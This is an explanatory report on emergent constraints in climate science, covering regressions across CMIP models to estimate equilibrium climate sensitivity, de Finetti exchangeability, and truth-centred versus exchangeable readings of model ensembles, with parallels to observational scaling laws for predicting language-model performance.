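# Treating the Earth or a future AI model as one more member of a set of models

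## Regressions fitted across climate models and language models

Nobody can yet measure how far the Earth will eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in its atmosphere doubles. Climate scientists can measure this warming in a few dozen computer models of the Earth, but the answers differ by more than a factor of three. One way to narrow the range is to find a quantity that correlates with the warming across models and has also been observed on the real Earth. Scientists plot warming against that quantity, fit a line through the models, and read off the warming at the Earth's observed value.

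AI researchers do much the same with language models, the programs behind chatbots. They fit a relation between existing models' scores on standard tests and their performance on a harder task, then use it to predict how well a model not used in the fit will do on that task. In both fields, the existing models form the *ensemble*. The *target* is the thing outside the ensemble that the analyst wants to predict, either the real Earth or a new language model.

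### Where climate models come from

A climate model is a program that steps the physics of the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice forward in time on a grid. Physicists know many of the equations well, but the grid is coarse. Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities*, put the atmosphere of a typical recent model at roughly 200 by 200 by 100 boxes, or four million in all. Each box is still much wider than a cloud, so the model has to represent what happens inside it with an approximate rule, called a parameterization, based on the quantities the grid does resolve. Most processes have several defensible parameterizations. Modelling groups have chosen different ones, so their models produce different future climates from the same rise in greenhouse gases.

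Weather forecasters face the same problem and have largely solved it by running a model on one hurricane after another and keeping the rules that forecast best. Climate scientists cannot do this, because there is only one Earth and its response to doubled carbon dioxide is still in the future.

Climate scientists can compare the models with each other. For four decades the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) has asked modelling centres to run the same experiments on the same inputs. The project moves through numbered phases as the models improve. The seventh, CMIP7, is under way, and Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*, expect more than 30 centres to contribute.

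The CMIP models were not drawn at random from a defined population, as a pollster might draw a thousand names from the electoral register, so we can't say how they relate to one. *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* (Knutti, Furrer and colleagues, 2009) examined the third phase, which had 23 models from 16 institutions, and described its models as "sampled neither randomly nor systematically". Groups took part if they had the interest and the resources, and most sent only the version they thought best. The result, usually called an "ensemble of opportunity", is a collection of best guesses, and nobody designed it to cover the range of models that someone could reasonably build. Some institutions sent two versions, and groups borrow code from each other, so the count of 23 overstates the number of independent models.

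Which models are included can change the results. In that same ensemble, projected temperatures for 2100 varied more between models under two lower-emission scenarios than under the high-emission one, although disagreement between models should grow with the warming. Knutti and colleagues traced this to fewer groups having run the high-emission scenario. When they kept only the models that had run all the scenarios, the spread under the two lower-emission scenarios shrank considerably.

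### The quantity everyone wants

*Equilibrium climate sensitivity* (ECS) is the rise in global average surface temperature after carbon dioxide doubles and the climate settles. Williamson and colleagues give a range of 1.5 to 6 °C across contemporary models. A full climate model needs thousands of simulated years to settle, so most groups estimate its ECS from a shorter run. The true equilibrium values are higher than these estimates, by a median of 17%. For decades the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C for the real Earth, and successive generations of models did little to narrow it.

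An *emergent constraint* is an attempt to reduce the uncertainty in equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) by regression. The *predictor*, x, is a quantity that every model simulates and that people have observed on the Earth. The *response*, y, is the quantity to be estimated, here ECS, which is available for every model but not for the Earth. If y increases with x across the ensemble, an observation of the Earth's x narrows the estimate of its y. The constraint is called "emergent" because each model gives only one point, so the relation appears only when the whole ensemble is plotted.

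The first well-established case is the feedback from melting snow. Warming melts snow and exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight and adds to the warming. Models differ almost threefold in how strong this feedback will be under climate change. A very similar feedback happens every spring, when satellites can observe it, and models with a strong spring feedback also have a strong one under climate change. This relation has held in three successive generations of CMIP models. It is one of the best emergent constraints because the two feedbacks are nearly the same process on different timescales.

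### One constraint in four steps

For ECS, the link between predictor and response is less direct. In 2018 Peter Cox, Chris Huntingford and Mark Williamson proposed a constraint based on year-to-year variations in global temperature. They started from one of the simplest models of the climate, a single body that is randomly heated and cooled and that loses λ extra units of heat to space for each degree it warms. If λ is small, the body has to warm a lot before its heat loss balances the extra heat from carbon dioxide, so its ECS is high. A small λ also makes random temperature fluctuations larger and slower to die away, so the year-to-year variations should carry information about ECS.

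Their measure of the wobble is

Ψ = σ / √(−ln α)

where σ is the standard deviation of yearly global temperature, with the long-term trend removed, and α is the correlation between one year's temperature and the next year's. Bigger swings raise Ψ, and so does a longer memory, because −ln α shrinks as α approaches 1. The reason for this particular combination is that the heat capacity of the body, which nobody knows well, cancels out. What remains is ECS = √2 × (F/σ_F) × Ψ, where F is the heating from doubled carbon dioxide and σ_F is the size of the random gusts.

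Williamson and Sansom (2019), in *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?*, refit this constraint, and their numbers are the ones to follow. (Sansom's co-author is the statistician Daniel Williamson. Mark Williamson, who helped to propose the constraint, is also the lead author of the 2020 review.)

1. Compute x and y in each model. Cox and his co-authors took 16 models from the fifth phase of CMIP, one per modelling centre, and worked out Ψ from each model's simulation of the climate since 1880. The ECS of each model comes from its carbon dioxide experiments.
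2. Fit a line. The refit gives ECS = 1.23 + 12.06 Ψ. The models do not sit exactly on it: the standard deviation of their responses around the line, the *residual spread*, is 0.59 °C.
3. Observe x for the Earth. The HadCRUT4 record of global temperature gives Ψ = 0.13, with a standard error of 0.016.
4. Read off y. 1.23 + 12.06 × 0.13 = 2.80 °C, with a 66% interval from 2.2 to 3.38 °C.

That interval is about 60% narrower than the IPCC's range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, a large reduction for a straight line fitted to 16 models.

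The theory predicts the slope well but doesn't explain the intercept. Cox and his co-authors predicted a slope of 12.2 before fitting. But the formula for ECS above has no constant term, so on the theory alone the line should pass through the origin, and a Ψ of 0.13 would then mean an ECS of about 1.6 °C. The other 1.2 °C comes from the fitted intercept. The constraint set off a lively dispute when it appeared. Schlund and co-authors tried it in 2020 on the next generation of models, CMIP6, and the result was "indeterminate", according to Williamson and colleagues, who include all three of the constraint's proposers.

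The estimate also depends on the choice of predictor. Constraints that use cloud properties tend to put the Earth's ECS at 3.5 to 4.1 °C, well above the estimate from temperature variability, although they use much the same models. Some correlations across an ensemble also arise by chance. Williamson and colleagues replaced each climate model with a random-number generator that produced 100 unrelated outputs. That makes 4,950 pairs, and with a small ensemble a fair number of them correlate strongly even though no physics connects them. Researchers therefore insist on a physical mechanism before they trust a fitted line.

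### The same procedure with language models

The AI version has the same parts. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) gathered about 100 publicly available language models. Their predictor comes from scores on standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The response is performance on something harder, such as working as an agent that has to carry out a task over many steps. They report that a relation fitted only to weaker models precisely predicted the agent performance of GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023. Such a relation is called an *observational scaling law* because the analyst collects models that other people have trained, instead of training a series of models of increasing size as an ordinary scaling law requires.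 AI forecasters have a great advantage over climate scientists because someone can run the new model on the hard task and measure the prediction's error.

### Two kinds of interval

The 66% interval in step four needs a closer look, because a regression yields two kinds of interval and it is easy to take one for the other. A *confidence interval* expresses uncertainty about the line. Suppose there were endless models of the same kind, all with a Ψ of 0.13: where would their average ECS lie? A *prediction interval* expresses uncertainty about one new point, which has no more reason to fall exactly on the line than the existing points have. For n models with residual spread s, the textbook standard errors at a predictor value x* are

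- for the line: s × √(1/n + d)
- for a new point: s × √(1 + 1/n + d)

where d grows as x* moves away from the average predictor in the ensemble. The whole difference is the 1 under the second root. As the ensemble grows, the first standard error shrinks towards zero. The second never falls below s, however many models anyone adds.

For the Cox constraint, Williamson and Sansom report standard deviations of 0.46 for the intercept and 2.62 for the slope, with a correlation of −0.95. These give the height of the line at Ψ = 0.13 a standard deviation of about 0.17 °C, which makes the 66% confidence interval roughly 2.6 to 3.0 °C. The prediction interval for a single new model with that Ψ is roughly 2.2 to 3.4 °C, about three and a half times as wide. The published interval for the Earth is also a prediction interval. It allows for the error in observing Ψ as well, but that error moves the answer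 by only 0.19 °C (12.06 × 0.016) and adds little to the residual spread of 0.59 °C, so nearly all the stated uncertainty about the Earth is disagreement among models.

Climate statisticians have published two kinds of interval for the Earth. Knutti and colleagues contrast methods that estimate a central tendency common to all the models with methods that predict what a new model would do. Uncertainty in the central tendency falls as models join the ensemble, while uncertainty about a new model stays about as wide as the range of the models. They call the choice "somewhat philosophical", since it depends on what the analyst is trying to estimate. It also changes the width of the interval by a factor of about three.

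### What puts the target on the line

The wide interval allows for scatter among models, but strictly it is an interval for a new climate model, not the Earth. The intercept, slope and residual spread all come from models, and the only observation from the Earth is the value of 0.13. If every model leaves out the same process, the models can all lie very close to the line even though the Earth does not. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) conceded that the available models "may share fundamental inadequacies, the effects of which cannot be quantified". Applying the line to the Earth, or to a language model that nobody has built yet, therefore needs further justification.

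An analyst must first state what the regression assumes about the target. Statisticians express this assumption in terms of exchangeability, which means, roughly, that the labels on the models carry no information. The analyst can treat the models as scattered around the truth or treat the truth as another draw from whatever produced the models, and has to choose between these views and check both against the observed climate. The analyst then has to decide whether the Earth can count as one more model at all, and how much to allow for errors that all the models share. Language models require the same judgement, first for a new model within the range of the existing ones, and then for one stronger than any in the ensemble, which lies beyond the data used to fit the line.

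## Stating what the regression assumes about the target

Draws are *exchangeable* if their joint probability stays the same however you shuffle their labels. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an urn holds nine red balls and one blue one, or nine blue and one red. You draw a ball, note its colour, put it back, shake the urn and draw again. Red then blue has a probability of 0.09, and so does blue then red. Order doesn't change the probability of longer runs either, so these draws are exchangeable.

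The draws are not independent, though. Before any draw, the chance that the second ball will be red is 0.5. After a red first draw, it rises to 0.82, because the first ball is evidence that the urn is the mostly red one. Someone who already knew the composition would learn nothing about the second draw from the first. *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (Poirier, 2010) points out that this possible dependence is what lets people learn from experience. In a regression across climate models, the intercept, slope and residual spread correspond to the unknown composition. The analyst learns something about the line from each model's result, and through the line something about the other models.

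The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out the consequences of this idea in the 1930s. He took probability to be a person's degree of belief, so he treated exchangeability as a property of beliefs about the draws. Assuming exchangeability greatly simplifies those beliefs. Fully describing beliefs about 16 yes-or-no outcomes takes 65,535 probabilities, but 16 are enough if the outcomes are exchangeable, because only the number of yeses matters.

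### De Finetti's theorem

Take a sequence of zeros and ones that could go on forever, and suppose that every finite stretch of it is exchangeable. By de Finetti's theorem, which Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, set out along with its later extensions, the probability of any particular run of n outcomes with s ones in it is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ pˢ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dμ(p)

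where μ is a probability distribution over p, the chance of a one. For the urn, μ puts half its weight on p = 0.9 and half on p = 0.1. In words, you may reason as if something fixed p once and for all, you didn't know its value, and every outcome was then an independent draw with that p.

Mathematicians later extended the theorem from zeros and ones to measured quantities. Williamson and Sansom write the version that a regression needs as

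p(y₁, …, yₙ | x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) π(θ) dθ

Here θ stands for the unknown parameters and π(θ) for the analyst's beliefs about them before seeing the models. Climate scientists can't claim that anyone drew the CMIP models at random, but the theorem lets them use the arithmetic of random draws if they judge the models exchangeable given their predictors. Williamson and Sansom add the straight line and the bell-shaped scatter around it as further assumptions, which an analyst has to defend separately because the theorem does not imply them.

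The exact theorem fails for some short sequences. Gavalakis and colleagues repeat an example from the statistician Persi Diaconis that amounts to drawing both balls, without replacement, from an urn with one red ball and one blue ball. Red-blue and blue-red each have a probability of one half, so the draws are exchangeable. But no mixture of independent draws can give this result, because p, the probability of red, would have to be 0 for certain to rule out two reds and 1 for certain to rule out two blues.

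Sixteen climate models and one Earth are also a short sequence, so the size of the error matters. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, showed that if k cases belong to a longer exchangeable sequence of n, some mixture of independent draws gives every event a probability within k(k − 1)/(2n) of its actual probability. For 17 cases, that is 136/n. For this bound to guarantee that no probability is wrong by more than one percentage point, the analyst must regard the 17 as part of an exchangeable set of at least 13,600.

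Nobody will build that many climate models, but the analyst only needs to be able to imagine more of the same kind. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) defends using de Finetti's formula for finite sequences on the same grounds as other large-sample approximations in statistics. The approximation would be poor if the models tended to differ from each other, as the two balls do, for instance because each centre deliberately made its model unlike the rest. A different and more serious problem is that shared code makes models resemble each other.

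### Three judgements

Someone who fits a line through climate models and uses it to estimate the Earth's value may be making any of three judgements, which are easy to confuse.

- **The models are exchangeable with each other.** Before seeing any results, the analyst has the same beliefs about the ECS of every model, about every pair of models, and so on.
- **The models are conditionally exchangeable.** Once the analyst knows each model's x, the models' names add nothing to the prediction of their y.
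- **The target is conditionally exchangeable with the models.** Once the analyst knows the Earth's x as well, the fact that it is the Earth adds nothing to the prediction of its y.

Plain exchangeability between models is rarely plausible once the predictors are known. If one model has a Ψ of 0.10 and another a Ψ of 0.20, anyone who trusts the Cox constraint expects a higher ECS from the second. McCullagh (2004), in *Exchangeability and Regression Models*, raises this as an apparent reason to think exchangeability has no role in regression. Conditioning on the predictor avoids this problem, because the analyst then moves each x along with its label when shuffling the models.

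An analyst can also judge the models exchangeable without judging them conditionally exchangeable. Suppose the analyst has no idea which of two models has the higher ECS, but knows that the developers of one adjusted it until its Ψ matched the observed record. Ψ is then a poorer guide to that model's ECS than to the other's, so the analyst needs to know which model is which when using Ψ to predict ECS.

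Neither judgement about the models involves the Earth. (On the truth-centred reading, which treats each model as the truth plus an error of its own, the models can be exchangeable with each other while the Earth is not exchangeable with any of them.) To get from the models to the Earth, the analyst has to calculate

p(y\* | x\*, ensemble) = ∫ p\*(y\* | x\*, θ) p(θ | ensemble) dθ

where x\* and y\* are the Earth's predictor and response, and p\* is what the analyst would believe about the Earth's response if θ were known exactly. The ensemble supplies the second factor, p(θ | ensemble), but it does nothing to fix p\*. The usual regression sets p\* equal to p, the distribution that applies to the models. That is the judgement that the target is conditionally exchangeable with the models, and without it there is no reason to read the Earth's value off the line.

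In *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, Lindley and Novick (1981) describe all statistical inference as going from a population or sample to a new individual, and they present exchangeability as one way to connect the two. When Ruan and co-authors predicted GPT-4's performance from weaker models, the new individual was GPT-4. They had to assume that, given GPT-4's benchmark scores, knowing the model was GPT-4 would not change the prediction.

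### Random draws or indifference to labels

Classical statistics relates the target to the regression line by treating the models' distances from the line as independent random errors with the same spread, and the Earth's distance as one more such error. This only makes sense if something about the models is random, and Williamson and Sansom consider two candidates for what that could be.

One possible source of randomness is the choice of models. CMIP would then be a random sample from a large population of possible models, and the Earth would be another draw from it. But CMIP is not a random sample, and it isn't clear what the population would contain, such as whether it would include models with grids too fine for any existing computer.

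The other possible source of randomness is the models themselves. But a climate model is deterministic, so chance can only enter through the starting conditions of a run. Each model's distance from the line would then be due to the natural variability its run happened to sample, and all the models would need the same amount of variability. Williamson and Sansom think neither explanation is defensible.

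In the Bayesian account, each model has a fixed ECS, as does the Earth, and the analyst is uncertain about the values, so nothing has to be random. The assumption is exchangeability, which Williamson and Sansom call "indifference over labels". As they point out, exchangeability is a property of what the analyst believes before seeing the results, whereas independence is a property of the models and how people chose them. Exchangeability is also a weaker assumption, since independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent, as in the urn example.

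When x\* is known and the Bayesian uses the *reference prior*, the two accounts give exactly the same interval for a new case, the textbook prediction interval. A Bayesian analysis needs a prior for the intercept, slope and variance, and the reference prior is the conventional choice for assuming as little as possible about them. It is flat over the intercept and slope and proportional to 1/σ² for the variance σ².

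Williamson and Sansom ran the Bayesian calculation for the Cox constraint, with a flat prior on the Earth's Ψ as well, and reproduced the published 66% interval of 2.2 to 3.38 °C. When they instead used a prior for the Earth's Ψ centred on 0.15 with a standard deviation of 1, the interval was almost the same (2.19 to 3.41 °C) and the median stayed at 2.80 °C.

A climate scientist who finds the story about random draws absurd cannot conclude that the interval is wrong, because a Bayesian analysis can produce the same interval without that story. But the Bayesian analysis still requires the Earth to be exchangeable with the models. Williamson and Sansom reject that assumption too, although they recommend the Bayesian approach.

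### A question the analyst can answer

Exchangeability is a condition on a whole joint distribution, which few people can inspect in their heads. A more manageable version is a question about labels:

*If two cases had the same x, would learning which was the real one change your prediction of y?*

For the Cox constraint, suppose you predict the ECS of two climates that both have a Ψ of 0.13. One is the Earth's and the other is a climate model's, but you don't know which is which. If learning which one is the Earth's would make you shift your prediction for it up or down, or keep the same centre but widen the interval, then the Earth is not exchangeable with the models for you.

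An analyst needs more than a vague feeling that the cases differ to reject exchangeability. Williamson and Sansom discuss a model that represents certain processes better than its rivals. This breaks exchangeability only if the analyst can explain how the better representation would change the distribution of y at a given x, for example by capturing a feedback that raises ECS. Even a much more realistic model may give no reason to predict a different response.

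The answer to the label question can also depend on when you ask it. Before seeing any models, you might have the same vague prediction for the Earth and for a model, and so answer no. After seeing 15 models fall close to a line, you would probably expect the sixteenth to do the same, but you might be less confident about the Earth. You would then have learned more from the 15 results about the sixteenth model than about the Earth. Exchangeability rules this out, because it requires every pair and every larger group of cases to be related in the same way. The safe procedure is to ask the label question again with the rest of the ensemble in view.

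The same question applies to two language models with identical benchmark scores, one in the ensemble and one unreleased. If you know that the unreleased model was trained by its developer on questions very like the benchmark's, you will expect it to do worse than the other on the hard task, so it matters which model is which.

### When the answer is yes within the ensemble

In some ensembles, the analyst cannot freely shuffle the members' labels, even before adding the target. Weather centres run many slightly different forecasts at once, and in the Canadian system the odd-numbered and even-numbered forecasts come from different models. *Post-processing multi-ensemble temperature and precipitation forecasts through an Exchangeable Gamma Normal model* (2018) suggests splitting such an ensemble into groups whose members are exchangeable with each other. Under this *partial exchangeability*,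 the analyst can shuffle labels within a group but not between groups.

The same paper describes how to check whether forecasts are exchangeable by ranking them from lowest to highest on each occasion. If they are exchangeable, each should occupy every rank about equally often. This check requires many occasions, but a climate model has only one ECS, so for ECS the analyst has to rely on what is known about how the models were developed.

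*Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024) uses a nested ensemble of 7,424 weather forecasts, 256 from each of 29 versions of an AI weather model. The forecasts from one version scatter around that version's average with standard deviation τ, and the version averages scatter around an overall average with standard deviation σ. If σ/τ is above 1, the version averages vary more than the forecasts within a version do, so it matters a good deal which version a forecast came from. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model, and Bernardo presents partial exchangeability as the judgement that leads to it. A climate scientist could group models by shared code in the same way, and an AI forecaster could group language models by developer.

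Grouping helps little with the Earth, because the Earth belongs to none of the groups. It would have to form its own group, with one member whose response nobody has observed. The analyst would then need to judge that group exchangeable with the others, so the difficult judgement would remain, but about groups instead of individual models.

*Second-order exchangeability* weakens the assumption in a different way, requiring only that every case has the same mean and variance and that every pair has the same covariance. For 16 models, an analyst then needs to specify three numbers instead of 16 means, 16 variances and 120 covariances. Second-order exchangeability also has a counterpart to de Finetti's theorem, in which each case is the sum of an uncertain part common to all cases and a remainder of its own, and the remainders are uncorrelated.

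Rougier, Goldstein and House (2013), in *Second-Order Exchangeability Analysis for Multimodel Ensembles*, use only means and variances to avoid specifying anything more detailed. They judge the models exchangeable with each other and give the Earth a looser relation to them, called coexchangeability. But a mean and a variance do not determine a 66% interval, so the analyst has to assume a shape for the distribution to get one.

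### Nobody believes it exactly

*Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model* (Lindley and Smith, 1972) proposed that an experimenter comparing crop varieties might reasonably treat their average yields as exchangeable before the experiment. The statistician Oscar Kempthorne asked whether this was realistic. If the cases were schools, he said, records would show that they differ widely and that pupils from different backgrounds perform differently. A climate scientist could raise the same objection about the models in CMIP, because their code and history are known in great detail.

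The complaint confuses exchangeable with identical. Draws from an urn are exchangeable even though they come out in different colours. Exchangeability fails when the analyst knows something about a particular case that bears on its result. If there are records for each school, the analyst can put them into the regression as predictors and ask whether the schools are exchangeable given the records. Poirier argues that a restriction like this describes someone's beliefs, which other researchers may or may not share, so it is neither true nor false of the world. Researchers can still argue about it. Anyone who rejects exchangeability should be able to point to the information that distinguishes the cases, and anyone who accepts it has to explain why that information doesn't affect the prediction.

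Poirier also quotes a well-known textbook remark, "In practice, ignorance implies exchangeability". This defence is much weaker for the Earth than for two unfamiliar models, because climate scientists know about the differences between the Earth and a program with grid boxes wider than clouds. They could set that knowledge aside, but the resulting interval would suit someone who didn't know which case was the Earth, and nobody is in that position.

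A better objection is that exact exchangeability commits the analyst in advance to ignoring the order of the models. Suppose the first eight models in a list all lie above the regression line and the last eight below it. An analyst who held the models to be exchangeable given x would have to treat this pattern as no more informative than the same distances from the line in a jumbled order. In practice, any sensible analyst would check whether the first eight shared some code.

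Williamson and Goldstein (2015) give a reasonable answer in *Posterior Belief Assessment* by treating a Bayesian analysis as a model of someone's judgement, useful if it is "representative enough". They don't think analysts believe every probability statement in their own calculations. On this view, an analyst can start from exchangeability and drop it when a pattern like this turns up.

An analyst can check the regression's assumptions about the models by looking at their distances from the ECS line. The Earth has only one distance from that line, and nobody has measured it. If it is wrong to treat the Earth as one more model, no pattern in this regression will reveal the mistake, so the analyst has to look for evidence in quantities that people have already observed.

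## Choosing between a truth-centred and an exchangeable reading

An analyst can judge the models exchangeable with each other without knowing what their values are scattered around. Experts at a 2010 IPCC meeting described two views of this, and Annan and Hargreaves (2011), in *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles*, wrote them as formulas. Let mᵢ be model i's value for a quantity such as ECS, and T the Earth's true value.

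- **Truth-centred reading:** mᵢ = T + eᵢ
- **Exchangeable reading:** mᵢ = M + eᵢ, and T = M + e₀

Each e is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. On the truth-centred reading, also called truth plus error, each model is the truth plus its own error. On the exchangeable reading, the models and the Earth are all draws from the same distribution, centred on M, so the Earth differs from M by e₀, which is typically as large as a model's distance from M.

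In both readings, the models' ECS values have spread σ around some centre. The readings differ only in whether the Earth is at that centre, so nobody can choose between them from those values alone.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Projections of Regional Climate Change* (Tebaldi, Smith and colleagues, 2004) took the truth-centred view. It estimated future warming in 22 regions from nine climate models and gave each model its own error variance. A model received more weight if its present-day temperature was close to the observed one and its projection was close to those of the other models. *Bayesian Modeling of Uncertainty in Ensembles of Climate Models* (Smith, Tebaldi and colleagues, 2009) extended the method.

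Räisänen and Palmer took the exchangeable view in 2001. They estimated the probability that warming would pass some threshold as the fraction of models in which it did. This only makes sense if the Earth is equally likely to behave like any of the models. Annan and Hargreaves (2010) later defended this reading under the name "statistically indistinguishable". They described the truth-centred view as dominant in climate science, although researchers in other fields more commonly used the exchangeable one.

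### The two readings without a predictor

Suppose 16 models have an average ECS of 3.2 °C with a standard deviation of 0.8 °C. Both readings give 3.2 °C as the best estimate for the Earth, but they give different uncertainties for that estimate.

On the truth-centred reading, the average of the 16 models is T plus the average of their errors. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error is 0.8/√16 = 0.2 °C.

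On the exchangeable reading, the average of the models is M plus the average of their errors, while the Earth's value is M + e₀. The difference between them is e₀ minus the average error, and its standard deviation is 0.8 × √(1 + 1/16) = 0.82 °C. Nearly all of that comes from e₀.

The 66% interval is about 3.0 to 3.4 °C under the truth-centred reading and 2.4 to 4.0 °C under the exchangeable one. With 1,600 models of the same kind, the truth-centred standard error would fall to 0.02 °C and the exchangeable one to 0.80 °C. Adding models makes the estimate of the distribution's centre more precise, and the truth-centred analyst needs only that estimate. The exchangeable analyst also needs to know how far the Earth is from the centre, and more models provide no information about that distance, e₀.

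### Why critics find the shrinking interval absurd

James Annan's blog post *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* (2010) points out that if the truth-centred reading were right, climate scientists could make essentially perfect predictions by building enough models and averaging them, without learning anything new about the climate or making further observations. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle, 2019) makes the same objection and calls the truth-centred assumption "unsupportable", because all climate models share some errors.

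Annan also used an argument that only requires counting to show how narrow the intervals get with existing models. The nine models used by Smith and colleagues illustrate the argument. Their climate sensitivities run from 1.25 to 4.53 °C, or from 2.29 to 3.59 °C without the lowest and the highest. How likely is the Earth to be inside that narrower range?

On the truth-centred reading, each model is equally likely to be above or below the truth, independently of the others. The Earth is outside the narrower range only if at least eight of the nine models are on the same side of the truth. The probability of that is 4%, so the Earth has a 96% probability of being inside. On the exchangeable reading, the Earth is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a ranking of itself and the nine models. Six of those places are inside the range, so the probability is 60%.

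For the CMIP3 models, Annan's version of this argument gave a 90% interval of 2.7 to 3.4 °C for climate sensitivity on the truth-centred reading. The IPCC's long-standing range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C is more than four times as wide, although the IPCC gives it a probability of only 66%. The exchangeable reading gave a 90% interval of 2.1 to 4.4 °C. Annan thought this was reasonable but partly lucky, because the most extreme models determine the ends of a 90% interval in such a small ensemble. He was more confident in the 70% interval of 2.3 to 4.3 °C.

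In Annan's reconstruction, people believed the truth-centred reading because they reasoned that all modellers are trying to simulate the same Earth, that nobody knows in advance whether a given model will come out too high or too low, and that the modellers work independently, so the models should scatter evenly around the truth. The weak step is independence. You can have no idea whether a model is too high or too low and still expect the next model to be wrong in the same direction. For example, if every group relies on the same mistaken account of how clouds form, all the models may be too high.

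Annan and Hargreaves explain more believably how an ensemble comes about. Modellers make choices that reflect their uncertain beliefs about the climate, so the models centre on the average of those beliefs. That average may be wrong. If the modellers are about as uncertain as they ought to be, the Earth will be roughly as far from the centre as a typical model.

Tebaldi and colleagues did have some evidence on their side. Earlier comparisons had found that the average of many models matched the observed climate better than individual models did, which is what you'd expect if the models scattered around the truth. But Annan and Hargreaves point to an identity that makes this unsurprising wherever the truth lies:

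average squared error of the models = average squared distance of the models from their mean + squared error of the mean

The mean's squared error is therefore always smaller than the models' average squared error, although an individual model may still beat the mean. Under the exchangeable reading, the Earth isn't at the centre of the distribution, but in the example with a spread of 0.8 °C, a typical model still has an error of 0.8 × √2 = 1.13 °C and the mean an error of only 0.82 °C.

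The truth-centred reading suits repeated measurements of one thing, such as readings of a room's temperature from 16 thermometers. Sansom and colleagues use a version of it for reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a forecasting model. They consider it natural there because every reanalysis is an attempt to approximate something observable. For the climate models in the same analysis, they choose a looser form of the exchangeable reading.

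### What each reading does to a regression

The effect on a regression can be derived in a few lines. The derivation was written for this report, although its truth-centred half has the same form as the equations of Smith and colleagues.

Start with the truth-centred reading, and suppose the models scatter around the Earth in both the predictor and the response:

xᵢ = x\* + aᵢ and yᵢ = y\* + bᵢ

Here x\* and y\* are the Earth's values, and aᵢ and bᵢ are model i's errors. For the regression to be of any use, the two errors must be related. Suppose that bᵢ = βaᵢ + rᵢ, where rᵢ is the part of the response error that the predictor error doesn't explain. Since aᵢ = xᵢ − x\*, this gives

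yᵢ = y\* + β(xᵢ − x\*) + rᵢ

This is a straight line with scatter rᵢ around it. At xᵢ = x\* the height of the line is exactly y\*, so the true line passes through the point representing the Earth. The analyst is uncertain only about where the true line is, and the confidence interval measures that uncertainty.

On the exchangeable reading, the models scatter around a centre (Mₓ, M_y), and so does the Earth. The same substitution, applied to the Earth, gives

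y\* = M_y + β(x\* − Mₓ) + r\*

The Earth now has its own distance from the line, r\*, drawn from the same distribution as the models' distances. Even an analyst who knew the line exactly would not know r\*, so the prediction interval applies.

The slope also means something different on each reading. On the truth-centred reading, it describes how errors in Ψ and ECS are related, so a model that overestimates Ψ also tends to overestimate ECS. On the exchangeable reading, it describes how Ψ and ECS vary together across possible climates, including the Earth's.

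An analyst could use the confidence interval without believing that the models centre on the Earth if there were another reason to think that r\* is zero, but it is hard to find one for the Cox constraint. In the theory behind the constraint, ECS depends on Ψ multiplied by F/σ_F, the heating from doubled carbon dioxide divided by the size of the random gusts. A model with an unusual F/σ_F will therefore lie off the line. The Earth has its own F/σ_F, and the theory gives no reason to expect that value to put the Earth exactly on a line fitted to 16 models.

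Smith and colleagues use both kinds of distribution. Their line passes through the Earth's true present and future temperatures, and the uncertainty about the future temperature shrinks as models are added. To check the method, they predicted the warming of each of the nine models from the other eight, using a wider distribution that includes that model's own error. This check can show that the method predicts a new model well, but not that the narrower distribution is right for the Earth.

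More recent work also reports uncertainty about the line. *Solar Cycle as a Distinct Line of Evidence* (2023) presents an emergent constraint on the transient climate response, the warming reached when gradually rising carbon dioxide has doubled. It plots 90% limits for the mean response at each predictor value and notes that the 90% interval for an individual model's response "could be much wider".

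The choice is easier for language models. Their developers weren't trying to approximate GPT-4, so there is no reason for the models to scatter around it. A forecaster willing to treat GPT-4 as one more model should use the prediction interval.

### The Cox constraint under both readings

The observation of the Earth's Ψ has an error of its own, which belongs in both intervals. The general recipe, which Williamson and colleagues give in their review, is to average the distribution of the response at each x over the distribution of the observed x:

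p(y) = ∫ p(y | x) p(x) dx

If the errors follow bell curves, this amounts to adding squared standard deviations. The choice of reading affects only p(y | x).

Both readings keep the centre at 2.80 °C. The uncertainty has up to three parts.

1. *The height of the line.* From the published uncertainties in the intercept and slope, its variance at Ψ = 0.13 is 0.46² + (0.13 × 2.62)² − 2 × 0.95 × 0.13 × 0.46 × 2.62 = 0.030, so its standard deviation is 0.17 °C.
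2. *The observation.* The error in Ψ again amounts to 0.19 °C of ECS.
3. *The Earth's own distance from the line.* This is zero on the truth-centred reading. On the exchangeable reading it has the residual spread of the models, 0.59 °C.

| | Truth-centred | Exchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the line | 0.17 °C | 0.17 °C |
| Observation error | 0.19 °C | 0.19 °C |
| Earth's distance from the line | 0 | 0.59 °C |
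| Combined standard deviation | 0.26 °C | 0.64 °C |
| 66% range | 2.55 to 3.05 °C | 2.19 to 3.41 °C |

A 66% range extends about 0.95 standard deviations on either side of the centre. The exchangeable range is about two and a half times as wide as the truth-centred range, and it matches the one Williamson and Sansom obtained by simulation when they gave the Earth's Ψ a weak prior.

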